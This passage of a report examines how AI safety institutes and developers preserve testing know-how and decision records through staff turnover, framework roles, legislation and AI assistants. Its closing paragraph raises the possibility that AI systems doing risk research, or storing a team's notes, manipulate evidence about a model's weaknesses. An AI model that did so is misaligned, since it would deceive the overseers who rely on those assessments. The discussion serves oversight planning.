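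This makes the institute's staff easier to replace, because a recruit from METR or Apollo already knows the main tool. It also makes them easier to poach, since they can be useful to another evaluator almost immediately.

The institute develops the software with Meridian Labs, which was founded by the software's creator, JJ Allaire. The institute therefore depends partly on an outside organisation for its main testing tool. This can be an advantage, because a reorganisation in Whitehall would not affect Meridian's staff. The number of contributors is a poor guide to who could replace Allaire, since someone who corrected one line counts as much as someone who understands the whole program. Most of the popular software projects that Avelino and colleagues studied had a truck factor of only one or two, meaning that the loss of one or two developers could stall the project.

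A separate collection of ready-made tests, Inspect Evals, has grown from about 90 in September 2025 to more than 200. Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, a funding page, lists the British and American government bodies among the collection's users. The maintainers explain there that the alternative is often unmaintained research code. They also develop best practices when they have the capacity, so this part of the field's shared memory depends partly on donors.

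According to Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals*, the maintainer, a London non-profit, now accepts code only from approved contributors. Others can report faults and send in their test logs. The restriction probably protects quality, but it leaves fewer people with practice at changing the code. Difficulty getting permission was one of the main obstacles for people who tried to revive abandoned software projects.

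The institute's Engineering Playbook covers the systems around the tests, such as secure places to run untrusted code and ways to record every request to a developer's model. AISI says this work is "rarely documented" and that each new team tends to develop it from scratch. AISI suggests other organisations could use the Playbook as a plan for building their own institute. If one did, the number of times it had to ask the British staff for help would be a good measure of how much the Playbook leaves out.

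### Records of results and reasons

A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Like the UK institute's elicitation protocol or NIST's testing guidance, it mainly shows a successor what people did or should do, and is less likely to explain why they rejected the alternatives.

Some newer records are meant to include reasons. In its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must review earlier decisions to use powerful models inside the company, safeguards that changed and safety goals the company missed. A new manager could read several reports to see which of her predecessors' expectations had been wrong.

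OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. These records would help a successor who has never met the people who made the decision. For example, if OpenAI accepted a risk because a model couldn't operate laboratory equipment, the successor would know to reopen the decision when a later version could.

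OpenAI is less firm about incidents. After an investigation, it may write a retrospective on the lessons "if needed". Staff might reasonably skip this after a near miss they fixed in an hour, but newcomers often lack an experienced colleague's memory of these small failures.

Secrecy limits how many people can learn from a record. Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with everyone who has regular clearance. This protects against losing knowledge when someone resigns much better than limiting access to a few people would. Outsiders get a more heavily redacted version, and in the United States they have even less to read because the centre has reportedly halted its public reports.

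Records also lose value as models improve. Inspect's tutorial uses HellaSwag as an example, a test of everyday common sense on which leading models matched people years ago. Testers can no longer use it to tell which new model is best, but they could still use it to check that new software gives an old model its usual score.

Safety frameworks can go out of date in the same way. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. Aleksander Madry, who led the Preparedness team in 2023, was away from the company when the rewrite was announced.

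### Procedures and judgement

The main objection to all these remedies is that documents preserve procedures but not judgement. Fogbank's makers could not have written down the importance of an impurity they did not know about. But Anthropic's first year under its scaling policy shows that written procedures can fail for several reasons, some of which are easier to fix.

Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included best-of-N, in which testers let a model answer several times and count its best attempt, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. Both were well known and easy to describe, so the problem was not tacit knowledge, and a better checklist would have helped. Anthropic began tracking such gaps, and it judged that there was a low risk it had seriously underestimated its models.

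Staff finished another set of evaluations three days late because they were improving their elicitation. Their judgement led Anthropic to improve the procedure by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

The policy had also required a safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. In one area, staff had not designed their tests to provide that margin and relied on rough estimates instead. Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. A successor could not have followed this rule, however carefully a predecessor had documented it.

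Judgement seems to matter most when a model is close to a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI's framework also treats test results as only part of the evidence and leaves the final decision to a "holistic judgment".

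Documents can still help people learn judgement if they preserve past cases in full. An institute could give a new tester the evidence from an old evaluation, hide the conclusion and ask what she would have decided. If she disagreed with the specialist who ran it, the two could discuss why. This exercise would take little effort while the specialist was still there, and it would show which parts of the specialist's reasoning the file left out. No institute or developer appears to have published results from one.

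### Copies at other institutes

When two national institutes test the same model together, each keeps some of the knowledge. American, British and Singaporean testers jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in a 2024 pilot, and larger groups of institutes ran further joint exercises in 2025. The British and American bodies worked together again on Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Joint testing can bring out knowledge that a manual leaves out. If two teams run the same test and get different scores, they have to find the setting that one of them never thought to mention. A tester in London might also still remember why the two teams excluded certain tasks, even after a mass resignation in Washington.

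How much each institute learns from a joint evaluation depends on how they divide the work. If the British team designs the attacks and the American team runs the statistics, each may understand only half of the evaluation, and losing either team would leave a gap. Institutes would be better protected if they occasionally swapped roles or repeated part of each other's work.

Governments can also restrict what their testers share. In September 2026, the White House asked companies to hold back new models from Britain. This affected access to the models rather than old results, but it showed how quickly political cooperation can weaken. After such a dispute, British testers would still have a joint report and its code, but they might lose informal advice from an American colleague, particularly if it concerned a classified test.

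### Duties attached to a post

A safety framework can make a duty outlast the person who performs it by assigning it to a post. Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, created a Responsible Scaling Officer, and later versions kept the post, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. The officer is responsible for putting the policy into practice, which includes approving decisions about new models and making sure the work has enough resources.

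The post has changed hands at least once. In 2024 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish, according to AI Productivity, a technology site. Both were co-founders, and McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer, so Kaplan could ask him about earlier decisions. The handover was close to ideal, but it depended on the two people involved. A successor hired from outside after a sudden departure would have a much harder start.

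The governance section of Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, has no provision for a deputy to the officer, a vacancy in the post or a handover. However, the officer shares some duties with others, so a vacancy would not affect every duty equally.

| Duty of the Responsible Scaling Officer | Who else has a role |
|---|---|
| Approving Risk Reports | The chief executive, and in some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
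| Proposing changes to the policy | The chief executive; the board approves them |
| Receiving reports of broken rules | At least one executive who does not report to the officer |
| Checking major contracts against the policy | Nobody named |
| Deciding how to interpret the policy | Nobody named |

Interpreting the policy is the duty that depends most on experience. Anthropic has published nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. It keeps a list of the changes and about once a year commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. A new officer could learn from the list and the reviews what the rules were and whether staff had followed them. She would need notes or help from her predecessor to learn what the arguments over an ambiguous phrase had been.

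OpenAI gives a similar role to a committee, which is less likely to become vacant. Its Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company and oversees the framework, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The group can recommend that the company approve a launch, test further or strengthen its safeguards, but senior executives make the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The chair rotates yearly, which may give several members experience of leading the group. The published descriptions of the group's role do not cover how an outgoing chair should brief the next one.

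Assigning duties to a team has worked less well. In 2023 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made the Preparedness team responsible for technical research, evaluation and monitoring, and required it to report regularly to the advisory group. By August 2026 Constantin was reporting a dispute over whether that team still existed. A framework can preserve a duty through a reorganisation only if somebody updates it to show who now has that duty.

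The safety committee of OpenAI's board provides another check. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had used its power to delay model releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on the company's structure. This testimony is better evidence than a written rule alone, but it doesn't show whether the committee would still use that power after Kolter left.

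A company can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic's early policies committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, and it dropped that commitment in February 2026. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, was not at Anthropic when it made the commitment. A newcomer may see more clearly that an old rule no longer works, or may underestimate what it was protecting. Anthropic still had founders who could explain the original reasoning, so lost memory probably doesn't explain this decision. In a follow-up, thezvi concludes that the new policy depends on trust because the company can change it at any time.

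### What the law requires

Governments have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to define who oversees, manages, monitors and checks the most serious risks, and to give those people adequate staff, money, computing power and access to information.

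This comes closest to a duty of continuity. If a company's only biological evaluator resigned and the company left the post empty for a year, the European Commission could reasonably ask whether it still had adequate staff. But the code does not require the company to name a successor or plan a handover before the evaluator leaves. The code also requires companies to keep old versions of a model's technical documentation for ten years after the model's release, which preserves the files but does less to ensure that someone can interpret them.

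California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and describe the internal governance that puts it into practice. They must publish any important change within 30 days, with a justification, and keep for five years any information they remove from the public version. These rules should leave a useful record of a company's reasons, but they don't require it to retain anyone who remembers the discussion.

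The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further on testing. It required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to make senior staff responsible for compliance. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. The original wording was more useful for continuity, because a record that lets an outsider repeat a test should also let a new employee repeat it.

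OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian law and the European code. Legislation can therefore make a company set out its procedures in a single document that remains when management changes. None of the Californian, New York or European rules requires a succession plan for the people who carry them out.

British financial regulators already have a similar requirement for banks, which must take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information needed to do the job. The regulators also encourage outgoing managers to write a handover note. A rule like this for AI developers could cover unresolved safety concerns, promises to outside testers and decisions due for review. It would make somebody ask people for their knowledge before they left, though it would not transfer their skill.

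Legislation could also make government institutes more stable. The UK institute's website describes it as a directorate of a government department, so ministers can change its name, remit and place in government without Parliament's approval. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised to legislate to make it an arm's-length body. The bill before the US House would give the American centre a legal basis too.

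A statute could require either body to keep its test records, publish staff turnover and always have a named deputy. It should probably leave the choice of tests to the staff, because a law that listed methods would soon require obsolete ones. The statute also couldn't make ministers provide enough money to hire a deputy.

### AI systems as organisational memory

The newest idea is to let AI systems store some of what a team knows. AISI publishes Inspect's manual in a form that AI assistants can read. The full version is about 185,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Meridian Labs provides instructions for coding agents on how to monitor a test, read its logs and analyse the results. A newcomer can therefore ask an assistant instead of a colleague how to write a scorer.

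The assistant improves on Answer Garden because it can combine pages and adapt an example to the question. But it can only explain what somebody has written down. If the manual omits the reason for a 30-message limit, the assistant may invent a plausible one, which would be worse than no answer. Neither organisation has published a comparison of how fast new testers learn with and without the assistant.

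Under its policy, Anthropic plans to go much further by keeping logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for security threats and other problems. It calls the goal "eyes on everything". Although the purpose is security, the logs could also help a new researcher find out who had tried an experiment before and what happened. They would be less useful for learning about ideas that colleagues rejected in informal conversation.

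AI systems can also carry on some of the work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological safeguards and met its goal of matching the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. This is the company's own assessment of performance on one task, and it doesn't measure how well a team copes after losing an expert. The team may also come to depend on the few people who know how to maintain such a system and when to distrust it.

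Anthropic says that once AI systems do much of the research behind a developer's risk assessments, the developer should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. The same concern applies to an AI system that stores a safety team's knowledge. A testing institute would be unwise to keep its only notes on a model's weaknesses in an assistant that runs on that model. It would need an independent copy and at least one person who knew the work well enough to notice if the assistant's version differed from it.
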